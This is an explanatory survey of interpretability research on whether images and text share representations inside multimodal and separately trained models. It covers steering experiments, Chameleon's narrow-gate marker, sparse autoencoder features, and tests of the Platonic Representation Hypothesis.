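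Interventions based on English words also affected how models handled other languages, arithmetic and audio. Adding the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad" made Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese text more positive, about as well as using the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words did. In sums such as 4 = 1 + 3, a vector made from English number words led the models to write 2 instead of 3 and then add "+1" to correct the total, with success rates that reached 90% or more. In SALMONN, a model for audio and text, intervening with the names of other animals changed the model's answer about whether a recorded animal was a mammal.

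These results support a common representation that affects the output, but Serra and colleagues found that image and text activations often lie in different regions. They measured the median cosine similarity between image and text activations for 10,000 images and captions from Flickr30k. In Chameleon it stayed below 0.10 in every layer. In Emu3 it started at about 0.2 and fell to 0, while in LLaVA it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When the researchers clustered the activations, each cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only one format, but LLaVA's later layers had mixed clusters.

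The two findings on Chameleon are compatible because Wu and colleagues measured how much more similar an image is to its own caption than to other captions. A photograph with a cosine of 0.08 to its own caption and 0.04 to other captions would pass their test, even though its vector is almost at right angles to every caption's vector. Chameleon has a modality gap inside the language model, much as CLIP has one between its encoders, but it still represents matching images and text in related ways.

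### Early and late layers

Earlier studies of adapter models concluded that images and text meet in the middle or late layers. Neo and colleagues used the logit lens to turn image patches into words. Venhoff and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on text reconstructed image activations well only in later layers. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) object that the logit lens is likely to miss similarities in early layers because it relies on a table meant for the final layer.

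Wybitul and colleagues instead generated pictures from the activations of words. To get a vector for a word such as "Jupiter", they took its activation at one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average activation of 100 other words. They then adjusted a plain grey image over 600 steps until its activations at that layer, minus those of the original grey image, pointed in the same direction as the word's vector. They asked another model, GPT-5, what the resulting picture showed. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the word's vector must have matched something Gemma also computes from pictures of Jupiter.

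The researchers did this for more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised over half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20 and partly recovered at layers 25 and 30, where it reached 15% to 25% for animals, celebrations and cities.

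The questions put to GPT-5 named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?", which made the answers easier to guess. A random guess at a season, for example, is right one time in four. Without the hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some of the pictures also contained the written word or a description of the concept, and the researchers didn't count how many. In those cases the model may have connected the word with a picture of writing. A failed picture doesn't prove that the representations differ, since the search may have missed a picture that would have worked.

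A simpler check with real photographs gave similar results for early and late layers. The activation for "apple" was closer to photographs of apples than to photographs of oranges, and the reverse held for "orange". But from about layer 15 to layer 22, both activations were closer to random noise than to any photograph of fruit. InternVL 3 8B, another adapter model, showed neither this pattern nor the drop in recognition, so both may be specific to Gemma 3.

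Text and image activations don't always become similar in the late layers either. Kravets and colleagues repeated the autoencoder test and found that image activations eventually resembled text activations in Gemma 2, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. The depth at which the formats meet seems to depend on the language model, even when the design is the same.

The early and late results also measure different things. An autoencoder has to reconstruct everything in an activation, including the patch's texture and position. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted each format's average and then looked for agreement in a single direction. An early activation could contain a direction for Jupiter that text and images share, along with a great deal of visual detail that a text autoencoder was never trained on.

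The similarity between a model's representations of speech and text also changes with depth. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared recorded and written sentences in 30 languages. In three models, the similarity fell in the first layers and then generally rose. In two of them, a written sentence was usually closer to its written translation in another language than to a recording of the same sentence. The exception was SONAR, which its developers had explicitly trained to give speech and text similar vectors.

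### How native models pass image information to text

Even if image and text activations stay apart in Chameleon and Emu3, the models must use information from a picture to answer a question about it. Serra and colleagues found that much of this information passes through a single position, the marker at the end of the image, which they call the narrow gate.

In these models, attention can bring in information only from earlier positions. The marker comes after every patch and before the question, so its activation can summarise the whole picture.

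The researchers first measured where the text positions direct their attention, using 10,000 photographs of animals, each followed by the words "This animal is a". In Chameleon, the marker received 40% to 50% of the attention from text to the image between layers 2 and 6, and at least 15% to 20% in the second half of the model. In Emu3, it received more than 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, it never received more than about 20%.

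Attention alone would have been misleading, because the last image patch received between 66% and 86% of the attention in Chameleon's middle and late layers but contained almost no information about the animal. The researchers checked this by counting how many of each activation's 30 nearest neighbours came from photographs of the same species. The share was close to zero for the last patch and above 0.4 for Chameleon's marker. LLaVA showed the opposite pattern, with ordinary patches above 0.4 and its marker below 0.1.

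Next, the researchers blocked the text's attention to either the marker or all the patches, and retested the models. The table shows the models' scores for answering questions about images (VQAv2) and writing captions (COCO), where higher is better.

| Model | Task | Nothing blocked | Marker blocked | Patches blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
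| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Blocking the marker, a single position, reduced Chameleon's performance far more than blocking all the image patches. LLaVA's performance didn't drop when the marker was blocked, but it lost almost all of it when the patches were. Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U behaved the same way. Emu3 is a weaker case than the paper's summary suggests. Its captions depended mainly on the marker, but its answers to questions depended more on the patches, and blocking the marker lowered the question score by only 16%.

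Replacing the marker's activation can also change the model's output. Serra and colleagues recorded the activation while the model processed a photograph of one animal, then inserted it while the model processed a photograph of another, leaving the patches unchanged. At the layers where this worked best, the model favoured the first animal in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. The same exchange had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

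In their colour experiment, Wu and colleagues changed Chameleon's patches instead, which also worked. This is consistent with the narrow gate, because a change to the patches can reach the marker in later layers and pass from there to the answer.

Serra and colleagues suggest three causes: the model has to generate images as well as text, it learns both formats from scratch, and its image tokens describe local appearance. Their comparison can't separate these causes, because Chameleon and Emu3 share all three. The first cause isn't sufficient, since Janus and VILA-U also generate images but have no gate. The architecture doesn't force a model to work this way either. When the researchers trained a native model further while hiding the marker from the text, it learned to get the information from the patches, and its scores without the marker approached its normal scores. Reducing the model's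 dependence on the marker could matter for security, because a single position that controls a model's output about a picture is an obvious target for manipulation.

### Features that respond to more than one format

The experiments so far compare or move whole activations. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into features, so researchers can check whether the same feature is active for the word "dog" and for a photograph of one.

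Anthropic trained such autoencoders on activations from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million features. The autoencoders' training data contained only text, but some features that were active for text about a thing were also active for images of it, and many were active across several languages. Some features responded both to instances of a concept and to abstract discussion of it.

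Anthropic then tested whether these features affect the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening individual features while the model ran. The output changed in ways that fitted the labels, both for harmless topics and for features connected with deception, flattery and bias. In Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model released briefly in 2024, strengthening the feature for the bridge made the model mention it in reply to most questions. These tests don't show that the model relies on the same feature when it processes a photograph. To test that, researchers would have to change the feature during that processing. Anthropic also cautioned that its set of features was incomplete and that it had no rigorous way to tell whether the features capture the model's actual computations.

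The eye features that Tarng and colleagues described in October 2025 respond to eyes in prose, ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters) and SVG code, which describes a drawing as a list of shapes. This shows that a feature can depend on what a piece of text depicts, even when the text contains no word for it. It can't show that photographs and words share features, because the model receives all three formats as text tokens from the same vocabulary, and none of them passes through an image encoder.

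The surrounding drawing determines whether the feature is active. An @ sign on its own doesn't activate the eye feature, but an @ sign after two lines that form the top of a head does. In SVG code, a small circle activates the eye feature only after a larger circle for the face, and the feature was no longer active when the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face. In a dog drawn by a person, no nose feature was active until they moved the nose code after the eye code. When they moved the mouth code away from the eye code in a different dog, drawn by a language model, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar.

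The researchers also changed a drawing while the model was producing it. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model, the version before it was trained as an assistant, to draw a face similar to a smiling one. When they weakened a feature tied to producing the word "smile", the model drew a straight mouth, and when they weakened it further, the model drew a frown. Strengthening a feature for "cat" added ears and whiskers. Anthropic calls notes like this one preliminary, and the evidence consists of selected examples.

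### One concept with two directions

Representations appear less unified in studies of joint embedding spaces. Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues reported in 2025 that most sparse autoencoder features in spaces like CLIP's respond mainly to either images or text. They also found pairs of features that link the two formats. Each pair has one image feature and one text feature, which point in similar directions and tend to be active for matching pictures and captions.

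The directions in such a pair can differ. In the work on baseball features, Lee and colleagues compared thousands of image and text features from CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. The more often two features were active together, the more similar their directions tended to be. But even among pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8, most directions were clearly different, as with "policeman", where the cosine was 0.50.

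These findings can both be true alongside Anthropic's, partly because the researchers looked in different places. CLIP's embeddings come from two separate encoders whose training leaves a gap between images and text, whereas Claude's middle layers process both with the same weights.

A second reason is that a feature can respond to a direction that only partly matches its own. Suppose an autoencoder trained only on text has a feature for baseball, and the image direction for baseball has a cosine of 0.58 with that feature's direction, as in CLIP. An activation of strength 10 along the text direction gives the feature a value of 10, and one of the same strength along the image direction gives it 10 × 0.58 = 5.8. If the feature counts as active above 3, it is active for both, and a researcher would call it multimodal.

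An autoencoder trained on text and images together, with enough features for both directions, would give the image activation a score of 10 on the new image feature and 5.8 on the text feature. If it keeps only the strongest entry, as in the proof by Lee and colleagues, it lists only the image feature. The same concept now appears as two features, although the model hasn't changed. The angle in Claude may be larger or smaller than in CLIP, so this calculation shows only that the two results can be compatible.

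Researchers can also push an autoencoder toward shared features. Dhimoïla and colleagues, whose work on the modality gap separated single-format features from shared ones, added a reward for entries that are active for both an image and its caption. Lee and colleagues analysed this reward for one concept whose image and text directions have a cosine of $\rho$. If the weight of the reward is below

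$$\lambda^* = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho},$$

the best solution keeps two features. Above it, the best solution has one feature, halfway between the two directions. For baseball, with $\rho = 0.58$, the switch comes at a weight of about 0.53. The single feature then fails to account for $(1-\rho)/2$, or 21%, of the squared length of each vector. A researcher who finds one shared feature this way has partly chosen the result.

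Lee and colleagues prefer to train one autoencoder for each format and then match the features by how often they are active together. They tested this on CLIP by using only the features to find the right caption for an image. A single autoencoder for both formats ranked the right caption first for 6.1% of the images, and the version with the added reward did so for 4.7%. The two separate autoencoders scored 0.0% before their features were matched and 16.0% afterward. An image feature and a text feature can therefore carry the same content even though their directions differ. But all the scores are low, so the features leave out much of what CLIP uses to match images with captions.

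The training rule matters inside language models too. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained a single autoencoder on both image and text activations from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an adapter model. Many of its features responded to scattered parts of a picture, such as a bench and some of the grass around it. The researchers then grouped neighbouring patches that attend to one another and added two penalties to the training rule. One discourages a feature from being active in several groups, and the other encourages the patches in a group to use the same few features.

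Both versions reproduced more than 99% of the variation in the activations. With the penalties, the share of features whose image and text meanings agreed rose by 4.3% at layer 5, even though the penalties applied only to image patches. Other language models described these meanings and judged whether they agreed, so some of the difference could come from those models. Still, two autoencoders that reproduce the activations about equally well can give different counts of shared concepts, and accurate reproduction doesn't show which count is right.

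Kravets and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed the model to suit the autoencoder. They trained the adapter so that existing text autoencoders could rebuild the image activations:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big\|\text{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell)-e^\ell\big\|^2,$$

where $e^\ell$ is an image activation at layer $\ell$ and $M$ is the set of layers they chose. The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text. On average, the most active text features matched something in the picture more than three times as often as before. This shows that a developer can make image activations fit the features a language model uses for text. The low rate before the change suggests that ordinary training leaves much of that undone.

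A feature with the right label may still respond in the wrong part of the picture. Kravets and colleagues took the strongest features that named an object in a photograph and checked whether each feature's most active patch lay inside the box around that object. With Gemma 2 2B as the language model, it did for 93% of the features when the image encoder was DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, but for only 20% when the encoder was CLIP. With CLIP, a patch of background could activate the feature for "cat". This is probably because CLIP's training rewards a good summary of the whole image, so its patches contain information about objects elsewhere in the image.

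To learn how a model gets from pixels to such a feature, researchers need circuit tracing, which follows how components in one layer affect those in later layers. The blocking experiments on Chameleon trace part of this route by showing which position the information passes through, but they don't identify the features that carry it. Tarng and colleagues likewise left open how Claude gets from the characters of a drawing to a feature for an eye.

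## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same structure

The vision-language models in the previous section all learned from images paired with text at some stage. Many other models learn from only one format. DINOv2, for example, learned from images without captions, and Llama 3.1 8B from text alone. If two such models arrange their representations of dogs, cats and cars in the same way, training on image-text pairs can't be the reason.

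### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that separately trained models become more alike as they improve. A photograph and its caption are two views of the same event. To predict either kind of data well, a model has to capture which things tend to occur together, so good models of images and good models of text should approach the same statistical description of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by the shadows they cast on a wall.

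Huh and colleagues expect separately trained models to move toward the same structure for three reasons. A representation that works for many tasks has to meet many constraints, which leaves fewer candidates. Larger networks can get closer to the best candidate. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They work out an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its best, it gives observations $a$ and $b$ vectors with the inner product

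$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leashes in 10% and both in 5%, the logarithm is log(0.05/0.01) = 1.61. Now suppose every scene has exactly one possible picture and one possible description. A model of pictures and a model of descriptions then face the same probabilities and learn the same inner products, apart from the constant. If the constants match too, the two sets of vectors can differ only by a rotation or a reflection.

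Real captions don't meet this condition, because people leave things out. If captions mention dogs in 10% of scenes but leashes in only 2%, always with a dog, the logarithm for the same pair becomes log(0.02/0.002) = 2.30. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that words can't convey everything about watching an eclipse and that a photograph can hardly express a belief in free speech. They suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their data contain the same information.

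Images and text do seem to agree on colour. Huh and colleagues counted how often pixel colours occur near each other in small photographs, and also took language models' embeddings of 20 colour words. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

### Comparing neighbours

Two separately trained models use different coordinates, so the cosine between a photograph's vector and its caption's vector means nothing. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. For each photograph, they find the $k$ most similar photographs according to the vision model. For its caption, they find the $k$ most similar captions according to the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all $n$ pairs:

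$$m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

In an example with four pairs, A to D, and $k = 2$, the photographs nearest to A might be B and C, and the captions nearest to A might be B and D. The lists share only B, so the score for A is 1/2. The order of the neighbours and their exact distances do not affect the score. With $n$ pairs, two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average.

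The original experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ten neighbours for each, so the chance level was about 0.01. Huh and colleagues compared each layer of a language model with each layer of a vision model and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better scored higher with the vision models, and scores generally rose with the vision models' ability too. The highest score overall was 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

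Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole pattern of similarities. For each model, researchers make a table of the inner products between all pairs of items, then subtract averages so that every row and column of the table has a mean of zero. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

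Here $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ are the two tables after the subtraction. CKA is 1 for the dog, cat and car vectors in the first section that differ by a 90-degree rotation, even though each word is at a right angle to its picture. It is 0.11 for the other set in that section, where each word has a cosine of at least 0.98 with its picture but the relations among the words differ from those among the pictures.

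CKA also counts pairs of items that have little to do with each other. Huh and colleagues give the example of an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact similarity may not be worth matching. They found only a very weak trend with CKA, which is partly why they preferred a measure based on nearest neighbours. The trend became clearer when they restricted a version of CKA to near neighbours.

### Correcting for model size

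*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that their vectors have more components. Unrelated vectors with thousands of components are nearly at right angles, so each model's table has large values on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere. Two such tables look alike even if the models have nothing in common. For random data, the CKA score grows roughly with the number of components divided by the number of items.

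The other problem is that keeping only the highest score among all pairs of layers gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that photographs no longer go with their own captions. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, find the highest score again and repeat this many times. The result is a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated data would exceed about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

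$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, for example.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85, because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and not on the length of the vectors. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

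Part of the effect of size might still be real. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that a wider model has more room to keep the directions for different attributes apart, so its similarities may reflect shared attributes more accurately. Shuffling the captions can't separate that benefit from everything else that changes with size, but it does show that much of the original CKA trend appears even when images aren't paired with the correct text.

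### Which items are related, and at what distance

CKA differs from the neighbour score in covering all pairs of items instead of only near ones, and in comparing numerical similarities instead of only which items are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues therefore couldn't tell which of these differences mattered.

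Their alternative connects the whole collection but ignores the exact distances. They link the two closest of the 1,024 items, then keep adding the shortest link that joins two unconnected groups until 1,023 links connect everything. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. They build one tree from the image vectors and one from the text vectors, and count the links the trees share. After the correction for size, this score still rose with model size, and all 204 model pairs scored above chance.

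They take this as evidence that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, barring ties, so the new score isn't independent of the old one. That may help explain their rank correlation of 0.968.

The same study then asked whether the distances agree. It gave each shared link a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_{\text{image}}-\log d_{\text{text}}|}{\tau}\right),$$

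where the two distances are on a common scale and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. (This $\tau$ isn't the threshold above.) If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the link counts as 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, as 0.39 when $\tau$ is 0.1, and as almost nothing when $\tau$ is 0.01. At these three settings, the tree score kept 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5% of its value. The neighbour score fell almost as fast.

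Some drop in scores is unavoidable because the weights can only lower them. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter, which is more informative. As models get larger, they seem to become more alike in which items they relate, but much less so in how far apart they place them.

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation in which each embedding is a sum of directions for the item's attributes, plus noise. A dog on a beach might combine directions for animals, fur, sand and daylight. Two models that recognise the same attributes can agree that another dog on a beach is a close match, but place it at different distances because they give different weight to fur and sand. In support, Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features often agree better across models than the original embeddings do. They also found more agreement for common words than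 for rare ones, as they would expect if more training examples reduce the noise.

### What happens in a larger collection

If models weight fur and sand differently, they should agree less on nearest neighbours when there are many similar pictures to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but enlarged the collection searched for neighbours, called the gallery, to as many as 15 million image–caption pairs. The score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

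Ten neighbours are about 1% of a gallery of 1,024 items, but less than 0.0001% of a gallery of 15 million. A fixed $k$ therefore becomes a finer test as the gallery grows. Suppose 2% of the items show dogs, and both models recognise dogs but rank them in unrelated ways. The small gallery contains about 20 dogs, so each model's ten neighbours for a dog image are a random half of them, and the expected score is 0.5. The large gallery contains 300,000 dogs, so two random choices of ten will almost never overlap, and the expected score drops to about 0.00003 even though the models' agreement hasn't changed.

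If $k$ grows with the gallery, the test stays equally coarse. When $k$ is 1% of 15 million, each model picks 150,000 of the 300,000 dogs, and the expected score is 0.5 again. In the actual experiment, the score also stayed stable when $k$ was 1% of the gallery. With a million items, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared at $k=10$ but returned at 1%.

A score can also fall because any two models differ in minor details. To check this, Koepke and colleagues compared models for the same format, such as two language models. These pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries, so models for the same format agree on fine distinctions that image and text models don't share. On this reading, the "local" agreement that remained after the correction by Gröger and colleagues was also coarse, because it covered the nearest 1% of a small collection.

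The larger galleries also complicate the comparison because captions and photographs can each have many good matches. When Koepke and colleagues added extra captions or generated images for the same item, the score fell again. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, because a denser set of captions can change which items are neighbours even if the models are no less alike.

They also tested whether the gap arises because captions leave out detail. They had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement improved with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, where the rank correlation between image distances and text distances was only 51% to 58% of the correlation between two vision models. Even with 500-word captions, the score at a fixed $k$ fell as the gallery grew.

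One result complicates their summary that image and text models share coarse structure and differ in fine detail. Within a single ImageNet class, where the distinctions are finest, the correlation between image and text models reached 77% to 85% of the level for two vision models, which is closer than for the collection as a whole. The larger galleries do show that close neighbours differ between the models, but the disagreement isn't confined to small differences within a category.

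### Better captions and stronger models

Koepke and colleagues also tested whether 55 newer language models continue the original trend. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two measures closer to next-word prediction, the trend partly continued.

The Wikipedia captions may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a more recent vision model, on several collections. The correlation between a language model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its neighbour score was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, whose captions people wrote to describe images in detail. It was still 0.59 when a language model cut the DOCCI captions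 to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues think that clean, visually informative captions matter more.

The trend also depends on which ability is tested. With DOCCI captions, the correlation was 0.73 for a science test but not significant for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scientific and general knowledge may overlap more than mathematical skill does with what a model learns from photographs.

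The best neighbour scores between image and text models were just above 0.3 on DOCCI and COCO. Two models of the same format reached about 0.5. The separately trained models also scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2. This can happen because contrastive training rewards placing a photograph close to its own caption, while the neighbour score compares how photographs relate to each other with how captions relate to each other.

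Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours in their main comparisons. The results count against the claim that the trend has stopped, but they do not address the finding that agreement falls sharply among much closer neighbours.

The measured agreement is also limited to part of each model. On the Wikipedia data, it appeared mainly in later layers but never peaked in the final ones. About 100 dimensions captured most of it, while the language models' full activations have 1,536 to 5,120.

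### Carrying a word's effect into another model

All of these tests compare vectors without changing anything in the models. Two models could arrange concepts the same way and still use them differently. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) therefore compared vectors by their effects on a model's output, then moved those vectors from one model to another.

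They used the Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 for work on Claude models. Let $u_t$ be the row for word $t$ in a language model's output table, which scores words from the final activation. If someone slightly changes an activation at an earlier layer $\ell$, the later layers turn this into a change in the final activation. The Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. Murphy and Brostow add up the effects on the current and later positions and average them over many passages, which gives a matrix $J_\ell$. The word's vector at that layer is

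$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t.$$

A small change $\delta$ to the activation changes the word's score by roughly $v_t\cdot\delta$, ignoring the final rescaling. The vector $v_t$ therefore points in the direction that raises the score most for a change of a given size. For example, suppose the score for "elephant" depends only on the first component of the final activation. If that component rises by 1 when the first component of an earlier activation rises by 1, and by 2 when the second component of the earlier activation rises by 1, the vector for "elephant" is (1, 2).

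Murphy and Brostow call the set of all these vectors a model's J-space. The logit lens, by contrast, uses $u_t$ itself at every layer and leaves out the effect of the later layers.

The next step is to find a rotation from one model's J-space to another's. Suppose $x_t$ is a word's vector in the first model and $y_t$ its vector in the second, after subtracting each model's average. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix $R$ that minimises

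$$\sum_t\|Rx_t-y_t\|^2$$

while preserving lengths and angles. If $X$ and $Y$ contain these vectors as rows, the solution comes from a standard factorisation, $Y^\top X=U\Sigma V^\top$, and is $R=UV^\top$. It can include a reflection. If the models have vectors of different lengths, the rotation applies only to the part of the space that it can match.

In the first section's example, the text vectors for "dog" and "cat" were (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the image vectors were (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). A 90-degree rotation fits both pairs. It also turns the text vector for "car", (0, 1), into the correct image vector, (−1, 0), even though "car" was not used to fit it. Murphy and Brostow run the same kind of test with thousands of words. They fit the rotation without some of the words and any others that share a stem with them, then check whether it works for the words left out.

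The researchers first tried rotating J-space vectors from one language model into another from a different developer, fitting each rotation on 6,000 words and testing it on 300 others. Pushing a model toward "dog" should also push it toward "puppy" more than toward "carburetor", so they compared these side effects over about 2,500 words. In the middle layers, the side effects of a rotated vector had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vector. An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch the space, reached 0.85. A rotation fitted on mismatched words did not work. Ordinary activations also transferred well, so J-space isn't the only way to match language models.

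### From text to image models

Murphy and Brostow then moved word vectors from language models into three kinds of image model.

The researchers tested Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. To replace a dog with an elephant, they subtracted a language model's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to the image patches of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL then answered that the picture showed an elephant. Three of the four language models they used had learned only from text. In another experiment, they placed two dog photographs side by side and changed the patches of only one. In 92% of the trials, Qwen3-VL named the new animal or object only in the changed half.

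SDXL generates images from a written prompt. The researchers added rotated vectors to the output of its two text encoders, both from the CLIP family. With the prompt "a photo of a wardrobe" and a vector for "fish" minus "wardrobe", SDXL generated an image of a fish.

The third test used 19 image classifiers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered ImageNet categories without any text. A classifier has an output row for each category, as a language model has one for each word. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others, leaving categories closely related to those 120 out of the fitting. A rotated word vector raised the score of the matching category, and a rotated category vector raised the score of the matching word in a language model. This worked in both directions for all 437 combinations of classifier and language model.

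The table compares the rotated vectors with an unrestricted linear map and with the receiving model's own vectors. The first three rows show how often the change succeeded, and the last two show how much the target's score rose relative to the others.

| Test | Rotation | Linear map | Own vector | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, half of the picture | 92% | – | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, whole picture | 87% | 84% | 99% | – |
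| SDXL | 55% | 66% | 89% | at most 0.2% |
| Language model to classifier | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
| Classifier to language model | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 | −0.01 |

A rise of 3 multiplies the odds of a category by about 20. This is a clear effect, but less than a quarter of what the classifier's own vector produces. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related categories. The target category rose more than all its relatives in 47% of the tests, compared with 29% by chance. The models' representations match much better for the general kind of thing than for the exact category, which is consistent with what Koepke and colleagues found.

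Unlike a neighbour score, these tests show that a vector from one model changes another model's output in a predictable way, for a word that the researchers didn't use to match the two. In the control, they used the same fitting method but paired vectors for mismatched words, and the effect almost disappeared, so the method isn't flexible enough to produce the result by itself.

As a control, GloVe vectors, which are computed from how often words occur together in text, worked in 51% of the Qwen3-VL tests. Plain rows from an output table, without the Jacobian step, worked in 78%, while the full method worked in 84% in the same comparison. Much of the success may therefore come from ordinary relations between words, which several kinds of model learn, and only a smaller part from how the layers process them.

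Qwen3-VL could also be repeating an inserted word regardless of the picture. To check, Murphy and Brostow added the same difference vectors to unrelated photographs, grey images and blank inputs. The model named the new object in 38%, 26% and 32% of cases respectively, so some of the effect doesn't depend on the old object being in the picture. But the vectors also changed the model's answers about properties. When the researchers asked about these without naming any object, 74% of the answers matched the new object, compared with 6% when they changed nothing.

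The three tests vary in strength as evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen3-VL learned from paired images and text, and the vectors for SDXL went into text encoders. Only the classifiers were trained without text, and they showed the weakest effect. Even their training data depended on people sorting the photographs into named categories, so a classifier could learn relations that match language partly because people chose what it had to distinguish.

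Results from vision models without such training support this concern. Murphy and Brostow added simple classifiers to DINOv2 and DINOv3 and compared their J-spaces with those of language models. The vision models had a mutual nearest-neighbour score of 0.140, lower than the 0.174 for versions with randomised layers. A score well above the $k/(n-1)$ chance level isn't enough to show that a network learned a shared structure, because an untrained network can score higher. The image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2 also lost their agreement once the researchers removed what the models' text encoders could explain.

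### Why a rotation might be enough

A successful rotation is surprising because Braun and colleagues showed that the later weights of a simple network can undo any stretching of its hidden vectors. If that were also true of these models, the angles between their vectors would be arbitrary.

Murphy and Brostow point out that transformers normally rescale each activation before using it. If a map doubles the first component of every activation, (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (2, 0) and (0, 1), and rescaling to length 1 restores the originals. But (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), which still points in a different direction from (1, 1) after rescaling. No fixed set of later weights can undo this for every input. Later weights can undo a rotation, because it leaves all lengths unchanged. The model's behaviour therefore fixes the angles in its J-space, which makes it reasonable to compare them with another model's.

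This doesn't explain why two models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the original hypothesis explains it, because models of the same world would learn the same relations between concepts, but they leave this to be tested later. The fit is only approximate, and they needed a list of matching words to find the rotation. A method called vec2vec tries to match embedding spaces without known pairs.

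### The version that survives

There is little support for the strong version of the hypothesis, that image and text models approach a single representation as they grow. The exact distances between items differ between image and text models, and the two disagree about which items are close neighbours even when two models of the same format agree. How agreement changes with ability depends on the captions and on the test of ability, and nobody has shown that the trend leads to full agreement.

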